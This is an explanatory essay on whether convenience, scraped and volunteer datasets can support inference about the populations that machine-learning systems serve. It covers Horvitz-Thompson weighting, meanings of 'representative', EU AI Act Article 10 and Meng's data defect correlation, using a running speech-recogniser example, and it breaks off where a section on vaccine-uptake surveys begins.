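# Can Convenience and Observational Datasets Support Inference About the Populations Machine-Learning Systems Serve?

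## Samples, populations and known inclusion probabilities

Statistical inference from samples means measuring some members of a group and drawing conclusions about the whole group. Governments estimate unemployment this way, and pollsters forecast elections. Machine-learning developers do the same when they fit a system to one set of examples, count its errors on another set, and take the count as evidence of how the system will perform for everyone who uses it. Whether the count supports that conclusion depends on how the examples got into the dataset.

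In a classical survey, a statistician selects the sample at random, using probabilities fixed in advance. Most machine-learning systems rely on data collected in other ways. Scraped data are text, images or recordings that a program copied from websites. Administrative data are records that an institution keeps to do its work, such as insurance claims, wages or arrests. Volunteer data come from people who chose to contribute, for instance by joining an online panel. Statisticians call all of these nonprobability samples because nobody knows how likely any given person or item was to be included.

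### A speech recogniser and its failure rate

A hypothetical speech recogniser, a program that turns spoken requests into text, serves 1,000,000 people, who make one request each. It fails for 20% of the 300,000 people over 60 and for 5% of the other 700,000. That makes 60,000 failures in the older group and 35,000 in the younger, so the true failure rate is 9.5%. The developer does not know this figure, because somebody would have to listen to each request and compare it with the program's text, and nobody will pay for a million such checks.

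The million people are the target population, the full set of units the developer's conclusion has to cover. They are also the system's deployment population, since the conclusion concerns a system in use. The estimand is the exact quantity the developer wants to learn, here the average failure rate. The 15-point gap between the age groups would be another estimand on the same population. An estimator is a rule for turning a sample into a guess at the estimand.

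An estimator's bias and variance describe how its estimates would behave if the developer repeated the sampling many times. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and its square root is the standard error. The developer calculates a 95% confidence interval from the sample, using a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95% of repetitions, although any single interval either contains the true value of 9.5% or does not.

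The inclusion probability of unit $k$, written $\pi_k$, is the chance that the unit enters the sample. Positivity requires every unit in the population to have an inclusion probability above zero. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) explain in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* that positivity can fail by accident, as when a web survey cannot reach households without internet, or by choice, as when a business survey leaves out firms below a size threshold. A probability sample is drawn by a random procedure in which every unit's inclusion probability is known and above zero.

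### Neyman's case for the random draw

The theory goes back to Neyman (1934), who presented *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* to the Royal Statistical Society. Statisticians then accepted both random and purposive selection as ways of choosing a sample, and thought them about equally good. Purposive selection meant picking groups whose averages on some known characteristics matched those of the whole country. The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had used it to pick 29 of Italy's 214 districts when they needed to preserve part of the 1921 census. Their sample agreed well with the country on the seven characteristics they had matched, but often poorly on others.

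Neyman traced the trouble to the assumption that the quantity of interest had a straight-line relation to the characteristic used for matching. Without that relation, Gini and Galvani's estimates were in general biased. When Neyman plotted mean income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, the line was far from straight. In a toy population of nine districts, one sample of four matched the population exactly on the control characteristic but gave an estimate 2.14 above the true mean of 3. Neyman's own method, applied to the same four districts, was off by 0.08.

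That method was stratified random sampling. The statistician divides the population into groups, called strata, draws at random within each, multiplies each stratum's sample mean by the stratum's size, and adds up the results to estimate the population total. Neyman wrote that the method's validity "does not depend upon any arbitrary hypothesis concerning the sampled population". It requires only that every stratum supply some units. Purposive selection rested on hypotheses that only an extensive enquiry could test, and such an enquiry would make the sample largely unnecessary.

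The same paper named confidence intervals, with which a statistician could now state the likely size of an error without knowing the true value. Neyman had advised on a survey of Polish workers that drew 1,621 of the country's 123,383 statistical districts, spread over 113 strata. He could put a limit on the probable error even though Poland had not yet published the census figures needed to check the results.

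### Dividing by the inclusion probability

Neyman's recipe is a special case of a more general one, which bears the names of Horvitz and Thompson (1952) after their article *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. Divide each observed value by the inclusion probability of its unit, and sum:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{k \in S} \frac{y_k}{\pi_k}$$

Here $S$ is the sample, $y_k$ is the value for unit $k$, and $\hat{T}$ estimates the population total. Dividing $\hat{T}$ by the population size $N$ gives an estimate of the mean. The factor $1/\pi_k$ is the unit's weight, usually interpreted as the number of population units that the sampled unit represents (Strief and Meeden, *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*).

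Suppose the developer draws 5,000 people at random from each age group and has their requests checked. Let $y_k$ be 1 if the recogniser failed for person $k$ and 0 otherwise.

| | Over 60 | 60 or under |
|---|---|---|
| People in the population | 300,000 | 700,000 |
| People drawn | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Inclusion probability | 1/60 | 1/140 |
| Weight | 60 | 140 |
| Failures in the sample, on average | 1,000 | 250 |
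| Failures after weighting | 60,000 | 35,000 |

A raw count would give 1,250 failures in 10,000 requests, or 12.5%. That is too high, because older people make up half of the sample but only 30% of the population. The weighted count is 95,000 failures in a million, or 9.5%. A real draw would differ slightly from these averages. For instance, the estimate would be 9.54% with 1,030 failures among the older people and 240 among the younger.

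The proof that the estimator has no bias takes two lines. Let $I_k$ equal 1 if unit $k$ enters the sample and 0 if it does not. The sum over the sample is then the same as a sum over the whole population $U$ in which the indicators switch off everyone who was not drawn. The average value of $I_k$ over repeated draws is $\pi_k$, by definition. So

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat{T}) = \sum_{k \in U} \mathbb{E}(I_k)\,\frac{y_k}{\pi_k} = \sum_{k \in U} \pi_k\,\frac{y_k}{\pi_k} = \sum_{k \in U} y_k .$$

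The last sum is the true total. The $y_k$ are fixed numbers, and only the indicators, which the developer controls, are random. The proof uses no model of the outcome, so it holds regardless of why the recogniser fails or whether its failures cluster among people with a particular accent.

Weighting by $1/\pi_k$ requires every inclusion probability to be above zero and known. If the developer's list omitted everyone over 60, the weighted total would average 35,000 failures, and drawing more young people would not change that. No other formula would help either, because the sample would be the same whether the recogniser failed for every older person or for none. The probabilities must be known because they determine the correct weights. If an arbitrary weight $w_k$ replaces $1/\pi_k$, the average estimate is $\sum_{k \in U} \pi_k w_k y_k$, which equals the true total for every possible pattern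 of failures only when $w_k = 1/\pi_k$ for every unit. An analyst who mistook the 10,000 people for a simple random sample of the million would give each of them a weight of 100 and report a failure rate of 12.5%.

The draw also supplies the margin of error. Dagdoug and Haziza give the variance of the estimated mean as

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k \in U}\sum_{\ell \in U} (\pi_{k\ell} - \pi_k\pi_\ell)\,\frac{y_k}{\pi_k}\,\frac{y_\ell}{\pi_\ell},$$

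where $\pi_{k\ell}$ is the chance that units $k$ and $\ell$ both enter the sample (and $\pi_{kk}$ is just $\pi_k$). If every pair has some chance of appearing together, the sample itself yields an unbiased estimate of this variance. In large samples the estimates follow the bell curve closely enough for a 95% interval to extend about 1.96 standard errors each way. For the recogniser the standard error is 0.27 percentage points, so a typical interval runs from about 9.0% to 10.0%.

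An unbiased estimator can still be inaccurate. The statistician Debabrata Basu illustrated this in 1971 with a story about a circus owner who wants the total weight of 50 elephants. The owner plans to weigh Sambo, an elephant of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this is not a probability sample, and sets up a draw that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the others with probability 1/4,900. The draw picks Sambo, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is Sambo's weight times 100/99. If it had picked Jumbo, the largest, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. Both estimates are absurd, but over repeated draws the estimates average to the correct total. The estimator works well when inclusion probabilities are roughly proportional to the values being totalled, and in the circus the probabilities were unrelated to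 the elephants' weights.

A more common difficulty is that people refuse to answer. Elliott and Valliant (2017), in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, report that the response rate of typical Pew Research Center telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012. A person's chance of appearing in the survey data is the known chance of selection times an unknown chance of responding. A survey that begins as a probability sample can therefore end up much closer to a volunteer sample.

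### Design-based and model-based inference

Design-based inference treats only the selection of the sample as random. *To model or not to model?*, a review of the debate over this approach, describes finite population sampling as perhaps the only area of statistics where it is the primary mode of analysis. Elsewhere, statisticians mostly use model-based inference, in which they treat the outcomes as random and model how those outcomes arise.

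In the model-based approach, the analyst estimates a population total by adding up the values in the sample and predicting the rest. For the recogniser, suppose the 10,000 checked requests contain 1,000 failures among older people and 250 among younger ones, and the analyst's model gives each age group its own failure rate. The model predicts failed requests for 20% of the 295,000 unseen older people and 5% of the 695,000 unseen younger people. Adding these 59,000 and 34,750 predicted failures to the 1,250 observed ones again gives a total of 95,000. A model with a single failure rate for everyone would predict 12.5% for both groups, giving a total of 125,000.

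So the two approaches can give the same number, but the justification differs. The model-based answer is right if, within each age group, people in the sample fail about as often as people outside it. Drawing the sample at random within each age group ensures this, up to chance error. If the 10,000 people had volunteered instead, we would have to assume it.

Elliott and Valliant express the difference with a factorisation. Let $Y$ stand for the outcomes of everyone in the population, $\delta$ for the list of who is in the sample, and $X$ for characteristics such as age. Then

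$$f(Y, \delta \mid X) = f(Y \mid X)\, f(\delta \mid Y, X).$$

In a probability sample with full response, the second factor reduces to $f(\delta \mid X)$, which the sampler chose and therefore knows. In a nonprobability sample, inclusion may depend on the outcome itself. For example, people whose requests keep failing may give up on the recogniser and send in no recordings. The recogniser would then fail less often for older people in the dataset than for older people in general. Without random selection from an explicit list, an analyst cannot compute selection probabilities and has to rely on assumptions to estimate weights.

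A good model can still get more precision out of a small sample, and even the circus owner's plan, a crude model, would have given a better estimate than the statistician's. Beaumont (2020), in *Are probability surveys bound to disappear for the production of official statistics?*, finds that design-based methods for using nonprobability data in official statistics are generally less efficient than model-based ones but avoid the risk of bias from a wrong model. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* favors models for both probability and nonprobability samples, but concedes that all models are wrong and that their intervals should therefore also perform well under repeated sampling. This can be checked where somebody controls the sampling, but it is hard to say what repeated sampling would mean for a scraped dataset.

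Dagdoug and Haziza describe an estimator that averages a model's predictions over the whole population, then corrects that average using the weighted prediction errors from a probability sample. If the prediction rule is fixed in advance, the estimator is unbiased even if its predictions are poor, and better predictions narrow the confidence interval.

### Independent draws in machine learning

Machine learning has a standard guarantee similar to Neyman's. Seldin (2025) sets it out in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. The guarantee assumes that training examples, each an input with its correct answer, and new cases are all drawn independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution (abbreviated i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed). Developers keep some examples out of training and measure the error rate on them. If nobody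 has used those examples to choose between systems, this error rate is an unbiased estimate of the expected error on new draws.

The held-out error rate also has a margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, implies that the error rate on $m$ held-out examples differs from the expected error rate by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With 10,000 examples, the gap is below 1.4 percentage points in at least 95% of cases. As in the survey, this calculation doesn't use a model of the outcome.

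In the survey, the probabilities come from a draw that somebody carried out from a listed population. In the machine-learning setting, the draw is an assumption about how the data arose, and the distribution is that of whatever process produced them. This assumption does not imply that the distribution will be the same in deployment.

Suppose the developer of the speech recogniser collects 100,000 recordings from volunteers, only 10% of whom are over 60, and that within each age group the recogniser fails as often on these recordings as it does in the population. The developer sets aside 10,000 recordings at random as a test set. The test error will be near 6.5%, with a 95% interval of about half a percentage point either way, while the recogniser fails 9.5% of its users. Each recording had a known inclusion probability of one in ten, so the test set is a probability sample of the 100,000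 recordings, but not of the recogniser's users.

The error splits into two parts. Write $L_P$ for the expected error rate under the distribution $P$ that produced the data, $L_Q$ for the rate under the deployment distribution $Q$, and $\hat{L}$ for the rate on the test set:

$$L_Q - \hat{L} = (L_Q - L_P) + (L_P - \hat{L}).$$

The second bracket shrinks as the test set grows, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds it. The first is 3 percentage points here, and more recordings from the same volunteers would not change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives everyday examples of how $P$ and $Q$ can differ, such as a medical model moving to another hospital or a vision system getting a new camera and a new climate. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split into training and test data as the one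 simple trick that machine learning depends on, and adds that results transfer badly from benchmarks to the real world for many reasons.

Some researchers have used inclusion probabilities in machine learning. *Design-based individual prediction* (2023) uses a probability design to select the examples for learning, which makes the resulting estimate of prediction error valid even if the predictor does not describe the world correctly. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) uses survey designs to choose which examples in a large unlabelled pool to label. The population in that work is the pool, so an estimate from the complete log of the recogniser's million requests covers the people the recogniser serves, while an estimate from the volunteers' 100,000 recordings covers only those recordings.

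## What the deployment population is, and what "representative" can mean

An estimate means little until somebody says which population it describes. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) revisits the American statistician W. Edwards Deming's 1942 example of a machine that makes bolts. The manufacturer sells the bolts in boxes of 100. The number of defective bolts in a particular box is fixed, and the manufacturer could find it by testing all 100 or estimate it by testing a few at random. But the manufacturer may also want to know how many defective bolts the machine produces on average, which includes bolts it has not made yet. Nobody can sample those, so the estimate relies on the same i.i.d. assumption as a held-out error rate.

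Statistical offices usually want to describe an existing population, while machine-learning developers usually want to learn about the process that generates cases. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (Schenk and Kern, 2024) points out that this is because developers train a model to predict outcomes for new cases.

### Four deployment populations

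Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads chest X-rays and wants to know how often the program misses a tumour. If the target population is everyone the hospital X-rayed last year, the hospital's records provide a list of them, which statisticians call a sampling frame. The list may leave out some patients or include people who do not belong, but staff can look for both kinds of error. Staff can draw 1,000 X-rays at random and ask radiologists to read them again, and Neyman's theory then applies in full. The records are much weaker evidence about everyone who lives near the hospital, because each resident's probability of being in them is unknown.

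The developer of an object detector may want it to work on any photograph a camera could take. A one-megapixel camera that stores 24 bits of colour for each pixel can produce $2^{24{,}000{,}000}$ different images. In principle, a computer could list these images and draw from them with equal probabilities, but nearly every image it drew would look like coloured static. The developer cares about the photographs people actually take, and how often each kind occurs depends on who points which camera at what. Defining the population as every photograph a camera could take leaves those frequencies unspecified, so there is no average error rate to estimate. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing a narrower population, such as the photographs that customers uploaded to one service in March. Those photographs can be listed, and a random sample from the list supports conclusions about them.

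No list of next year's chatbot requests exists today, so a test on this year's requests is informative about them only if the two years are similar. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) quotes the statistician David Hand's view that this kind of assumption is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". However, the operator can set up a program to select each request with a probability of 1 in 1,000 as it arrives, and reviewers can grade the answers to the selected requests. By the end of next year, the operator will have a probability sample of that year's requests, but the estimate will then describe a past year.

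The hardest case is a population that changes because the system is in use. Suppose half of the speech recogniser's 300,000 older users leave because they are tired of its mistakes. The remaining 150,000 older users and 700,000 younger ones experience 65,000 failures in total, so the failure rate falls from 9.5% to 7.6% although the recogniser has not improved. The developer can list the current users on any day and sample from the list, but a sample from before the release cannot include its effects, and a sample from after it misses the people who left. The developer therefore has to specify which users the estimate covers, on what date and with which version of the system.

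Chasalow and Levy describe a much older case in which data about the past affected the future. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black applicants the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and justified this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. Activists replied that figures from so soon after slavery could not represent the future, and that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed. The insurers' policy also reinforced the inequality that had helped to produce the figures. Even an accurate description of the population at the time would not have settled whether insurers should use it to set unequal terms.

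### Senses of "representative"

Even when a developer has named the population, it's often unclear what it means to call a dataset representative of it. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued uses of the word in a series of papers in 1979 and 1980. According to Chasalow and Levy, Kruskal and Mosteller found that writers used it to mean a miniature of the population, a typical case, coverage of the population's variety or the absence of selective forces, and sometimes just to praise the data in general.

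Anders Nicolai Kiaer, the Norwegian statistician who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, wanted a sample to be a miniature of its population. He compared the population to a large barrel and the sample to a small one. If samples from both barrels show practically the same composition, a closer analysis of the small barrel should reveal what is in the large one. Chasalow and Levy object that a perfect miniature is impossible, because it would have to match the population on every variable and every combination of variables. In practice, someone chooses a few variables to match, and the sample may differ from the population on the rest.

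Kiaer also experimented with selecting people by the first letters of their surnames, so that nobody's preferences could influence who was included. Later statisticians replaced such rules with random draws. A random draw can produce a lopsided sample by chance, but it gives statisticians a reason to trust the sample on characteristics they cannot check. Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling and estimation instead of to the sample. By that standard, a method can be representative even if the sample is deliberately out of proportion, as when the developer drew 5,000 people from each age group.

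"Representative" can also mean typical. For *Middletown* (1929), the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd studied Muncie, Indiana, which they chose to be "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They also wanted a town with few Black or foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an American industrial city, and they left Black residents out of their results. Newspapers still treated the book as a portrait of the country.

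Political representation adds a further complication, because people may want a representative who resembles them or one who is better informed than they are. The US Department of Agriculture once relied on volunteer crop reporters, chosen for their good judgement, to estimate the harvests of their neighbourhoods. When the estimates proved inaccurate in the 1920s, the department asked farmers to report only on their own farms. The accuracy of the estimates then depended on whether the volunteers' farms were like everyone else's, and the qualities for which the volunteers had been chosen became a source of bias. The department eventually adopted probability sampling.

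In machine learning, "representative" often means coverage. Buolamwini and Raji, who study bias in face recognition, use "user-representative" for test sets with equal numbers from each subgroup of users. Equal numbers help reveal a high error rate in a small group, but the test set is not a miniature of the user population unless the groups are equally large. Other researchers call a subset representative when it preserves the variety of a larger dataset, but this doesn't show that the larger dataset resembles the users.

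The speech recogniser shows how much these senses of "representative" can differ. The table compares four datasets that its developer might collect. In the second, the older people who have the most trouble have given up and do not volunteer, so the recogniser fails for only 12% of the older volunteers instead of 20%. The fourth rests on the assumption that the average user is in their forties.

| Dataset | Representative as | Not representative as | Failure rate, on average |
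|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people drawn at random from each age group | Random sample; coverage of both age groups | Miniature | 12.5% raw, 9.5% weighted |
| 3,000 older and 7,000 younger volunteers | Miniature by age; coverage of both age groups | Random sample | 7.1% |
| 1,000 people drawn at random from all users | Random sample | Coverage of small groups | 9.5% |
| 10,000 volunteers in their forties | Typical case | Miniature; coverage; random sample | 5% |

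The volunteers in the second row match the population's ages exactly, but their failure rate is further from the true 9.5% than the weighted rate from the first row, where the ages do not match. The third dataset gives the right answer on average but can miss small groups. If 1,000 of the million users share a rare accent, a random sample of 1,000 users has about a 37% chance of including none of them. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" can "rarely stand alone", and a developer who uses the word should say whom the data represent and in what respect.

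### Whether science needs representative samples

In *Why Representativeness Should Be Avoided* (2013), the epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman, John Gallacher and Elizabeth Hatch argued that scientists seek general statements about nature, while a representative sample supports only statements about one population. They thought researchers should concentrate on controlling for confounders, other factors that could explain an apparent link between a cause and a disease. Their examples included animal experiments, in which researchers don't try to sample from all animals.

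Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, largely agreed. Physicians choose treatments using trials from other countries and earlier years, and biologists apply genetic findings from fruit flies to humans. But Elwood added that representativeness is critical when a study measures how common something is.

A small extension of the recogniser example makes the difference concrete. The developer adds a noise filter and tests it by switching it on for a randomly chosen half of the participants. The filter lowers the failure rate by 8 percentage points among people over 60 and by 1 point among everyone else. With equal numbers from each age group, the average improvement is 4.5 points. Among the recogniser's users it is

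$$0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times 1 = 3.1 \text{ points}.$$

The equal-sized groups work well for learning how the filter's effect depends on age. To say how much the filter would help users overall, the developer also needs to know what share of users is in each age group. If the filter helped both groups equally, those shares would not matter.

Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, think Rothman's argument conflates these two aims. In their analysis, a sample can reliably show the effect of a cause in a target population if the same causal mechanism operates in both and the other factors that alter the effect have the same distribution. The sample need not be a miniature of the whole population, because characteristics that do not affect the result may differ, but the researcher has to know which characteristics matter. Nohr (2013)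 noted in the original debate that even a well-established cause may be more or less important in another population, because its importance depends on the other causes present there, and those change over time.

In a reply to their critics in the same journal, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch accepted that public-health officials may need representative samples to describe a population's health. To study groups that earlier research had neglected, they recommended oversampling as more efficient. Oversampling is also more efficient for measuring the recogniser's failure rate among older users. A simple random sample of 10,000 users contains about 3,000 older people and gives a standard error of 0.73 percentage points for that rate. Drawing 5,000 older people instead reduces it to 0.57.

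The main dissent came from Ebrahim and Davey Smith (2013), who worried that selection can distort the apparent mechanism as well as the description. They pointed to a large American cohort of volunteers in which heavy drinkers had fewer strokes, even though alcohol raises blood pressure, a major cause of stroke. Heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study are probably healthier in other ways than most heavy drinkers, while the moderate drinkers and non-drinkers who volunteer may be more typical of their groups. If so, drinking could appear to protect against stroke among the volunteers even if it has no protective effect.

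Both sides discussed UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 volunteers, 5.5% of those invited. Elwood cited it as a study whose comparisons could be valid without a representative sample. Ebrahim and Davey Smith expected it to work well for most genetic questions, because genes are unlikely to influence who volunteers, but urged caution about everything else. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability in an Era of Digital and Big Data* (Chiolero, 2026) describes a later study that reweighted the volunteers to resemble the people invited. Nearly all the associations it examined between pairs of demographic characteristics were biased, and some changed sign. Another study found substantial changes in genetic correlations after weighting, which suggests that even the genetic results need care.

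Rothman, Hatch and colleagues (2016), in *Perils and potentials of self-selected entry to epidemiological studies and surveys*, accept that selection bias can arise in studies that recruit over the internet, but deny that unrepresentative sampling is the underlying problem. An unrepresentative sample can indeed give the right causal answer, as the noise filter shows. But a developer who reports a system's failure rate among its users is describing a population, and Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch themselves accept representative samples for that kind of task.

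Chiolero would replace representativeness with transportability, which is how well a finding applies to a target population that the researcher has named. The researcher identifies the characteristics that alter the result, compares their distribution in the study and the target, and adjusts for the differences. This is difficult for much of the data from phones, search engines and social media, because researchers cannot identify the population that produced the data.

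### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires representative data by law. Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and some medical devices. These data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as far as possible free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*). They must also have appropriate statistical properties, where applicable with regard to the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

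Article 10's requirement is closest to coverage, judged against the deployment population. Because it refers to the system's intended purpose, a provider cannot assess a dataset without saying where and for whom the system will work. But it does not require a random draw or known inclusion probabilities. A provider could recruit plenty of volunteers from every relevant group, reasonably argue that the data are sufficiently representative, and still be unable to calculate a design-based margin of error for the system's users.

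Providers must also look for gaps in the data and for harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations" (as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*). This describes the problem of a population that changes because the system is in use. Checking for bias may require sensitive information, since it is hard to tell whether a system works worse for one ethnic group without knowing the ethnicity of the people in the dataset. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such information in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

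The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so Article 10 does not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the date is 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that providers could follow to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, so providers still have no finished standard for judging whether their data are "sufficiently representative".

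## How selection bias can outweigh a large sample

Suppose 10,000 of the speech recogniser's million users volunteer recordings, and only 500 of them are over 60. The recogniser fails for 20% of the older volunteers and 5% of the younger ones, the same rates as among all users. That makes 575 failures, or 5.75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3% to 6.2%. The true rate is 9.5%, because 30% of all users are over 60. If 100,000 people volunteered in the same age mix, the estimate would still be 5.75% but the interval would narrow to 5.6% to 5.9%, so the developer would be more confident in an estimate that is just as far from the true rate.

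In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) described the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Meng derived an exact formula for the error in a sample estimate, which lets statisticians compare a large nonprobability sample with a small random one.

### The data defect correlation

As before, let $I_k$ equal 1 if person $k$ is in the dataset and 0 otherwise, and let $y_k$ be the quantity measured. Write $\bar{y}$ for the average of $y$ in the dataset, $\bar{Y}$ for its average in the population, and $f$ for the share of the population that the dataset records. The covariance of $I$ and $y$ across the whole population is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The average of $I$ is $f$. The average of the product is the dataset's total divided by the population size, which equals $f\bar{y}$. So

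$$\mathrm{Cov}(I, y) = f\bar{y} - f\bar{Y} = f(\bar{y} - \bar{Y}).$$

A covariance is also the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $I$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, because $I$ takes only the values 0 and 1. Substituting this and dividing by $f$ gives Meng's identity:

$$\bar{y} - \bar{Y} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the population standard deviation of $y$, and $\rho$ is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across the whole population between being in the dataset and $y$. The identity follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any dataset, random or not, as long as the recorded values are correct.

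For the volunteers, the error is −0.0375, $\sqrt{0.99/0.01}$ is 9.95, and $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.095 \times 0.905}$, or 0.293. The correlation is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{-0.0375}{9.95 \times 0.293} \approx -0.013.$$

It is negative because the people for whom the recogniser fails are less likely to volunteer.

A correlation of −0.013 is large compared with what random sampling produces, although most research would treat it as negligible. In a simple random sample from a population of $N$ people, the correlation averages zero and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, or 0.001 for a million people. The volunteers' correlation is 13 times as large, so their error is 13 times the standard error of a random sample of 10,000. A dataset that covers only a small share of the population also limits how large the correlation can be. Meng calculates that if 1% of voters respond to a poll and the population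 is evenly split, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.1, even if every respondent supports the same candidate.

Nobody can calculate the correlation from the dataset alone, because everyone in the dataset has $I_k = 1$. The calculation also requires the true population average, which is what the developer is trying to estimate. So researchers have mostly studied the correlation in elections and vaccination campaigns, where an official count eventually becomes available.

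### Error-based effective sample size

A simple random sample of $n$ people has a squared standard error of about $\sigma^2/n$. Setting this equal to the squared error of the dataset gives the error-based effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would typically be as far off:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{(\bar{y} - \bar{Y})^2} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

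The developer would have done as well with a random sample of about 61 users (0.0860/0.00141) as with the 10,000 volunteers. That number would be the same with 100,000 volunteers in the same age mix. The Kish effective sample size, an older measure, would be 10,000 for the original unweighted volunteers, because it accounts for precision lost through unequal weights but not for bias.

Meng applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election, using the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey. Public records confirmed that 35,829 of its respondents had voted. Meng compared their unweighted answers with the result in each state. For Hillary Clinton's supporters, the state correlations centred on zero. For Donald Trump's, they were almost all negative and centred near −0.005, so his supporters were less likely to take part.

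Meng then guessed that all the polls in the last weeks of the campaign might together have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With a correlation of −0.005, those responses would be as informative as about 400 random ones. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, instead of the 0.06 points expected from a random sample of 2.3 million. If the population is evenly split, this correlation corresponds to a response rate of 0.95% among Trump's supporters and 1.05% among everyone else, so the combined polls would put his support at 47.5% instead of 50%.

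The effective size of 400 depends on the correlation in the combined polls being the same as in the survey, whose confirmed voters made up about 0.03% of everyone who voted. If the combined polls had instead under-represented Trump's supporters by the same proportion as the survey did, the correlation would have been about six times larger and the effective size around 10.

The identity also helps answer a question that prompted Meng's work, whether to trust a 1% survey with a 60% response rate or a self-reported administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. The administrative dataset has the smaller error if its correlation is less than about 26 times the survey's. For a population the size of the US electorate, Meng assumed that nonresponse had made the survey's correlation five times what random sampling would produce. The administrative dataset would then have the smaller error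 as long as its correlation stayed below 0.0068, which was larger than any correlation in the election data. If it covered only half the population, the limit would fall to 0.0034, and Meng would no longer be confident in the dataset.

### Whether error grows with the population

Dividing the error by the standard error of a simple random sample of the same size leaves $\sqrt{N-1} \times \rho$. Among datasets with the same correlation $\rho$, the error relative to random sampling therefore grows with the square root of the population size $N$, which Meng calls the law of large populations. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a set of questions and answers about surveys of vaccination, describes the law as error increasing with population size "all else fixed". So it matters whether the correlation stays fixed as the population grows.

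Suppose the speech recogniser's service grows to 100 million users. The age mix and failure rates stay the same, and 5% of the volunteers are still over 60. The table compares the original million users with two versions of the larger service.

| | 1 million users, 10,000 volunteers | 100 million users, 1 million volunteers | 100 million users, 10,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users recorded | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
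| Error in the failure rate | −3.75 points | −3.75 points | −3.75 points |
| Data defect correlation | −0.0129 | −0.0129 | −0.0013 |
| Standard error of a random sample of the same size | 0.29 points | 0.029 points | 0.29 points |
| Size of the error in those standard errors | 13 | 129 | 13 |

With a million volunteers, the correlation stays the same and the relative error is ten times as large, as the law predicts. The estimate itself is no worse than before. The relative error grows only because a random sample of a million people would be so accurate. With 10,000 volunteers and the same strength of selection, the correlation shrinks by a factor of ten and the relative error does not grow. If the correlation had stayed at −0.0129 with 10,000 volunteers, the identity would give an error of −38 points, which is impossible when the true failure rate is 9.5%.

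The statistician Roderick Little objected to the law in 2023, in *The “Law of Large Populations” Does Not Herald a Paradigm Shift*, which Dominic Ricottone's wiki summarises. Little writes the bias as $(1-f)$ times the difference between the average for the people recorded and the average for everyone else. For the original volunteers, the bias is 0.99 × (5.75 − 9.54) = −3.75 points, as before. When a dataset records only a small share of the population, the bias nearly equals the difference between the two averages, however large the population is.

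Meng's evidence for the law is that the survey's errors on Trump's vote, measured in standard errors, were larger in states with more voters. On a logarithmic scale the slope was 0.44, with a standard error of 0.09. The law predicts 0.5, and a survey without selection bias should have a slope of zero. For Clinton the slope was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.16. This is good evidence that the survey under-represented Trump's supporters, but weaker evidence that a large population is itself a problem, because a national survey usually has more respondents in larger states. If the survey reached the same share of voters in every state, a bias of the same number of percentage points everywhere would also produce a slope of 0.5.

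### Three surveys of vaccine uptake

Statisticians had an unusual chance to check large surveys during the Covid-19 vaccination campaign. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys of American adults with official counts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from January to May 2021. The last row of the table applies the formula for error-based effective sample size to each survey's error in mid-May, when about 62% of adults had received a first dose.

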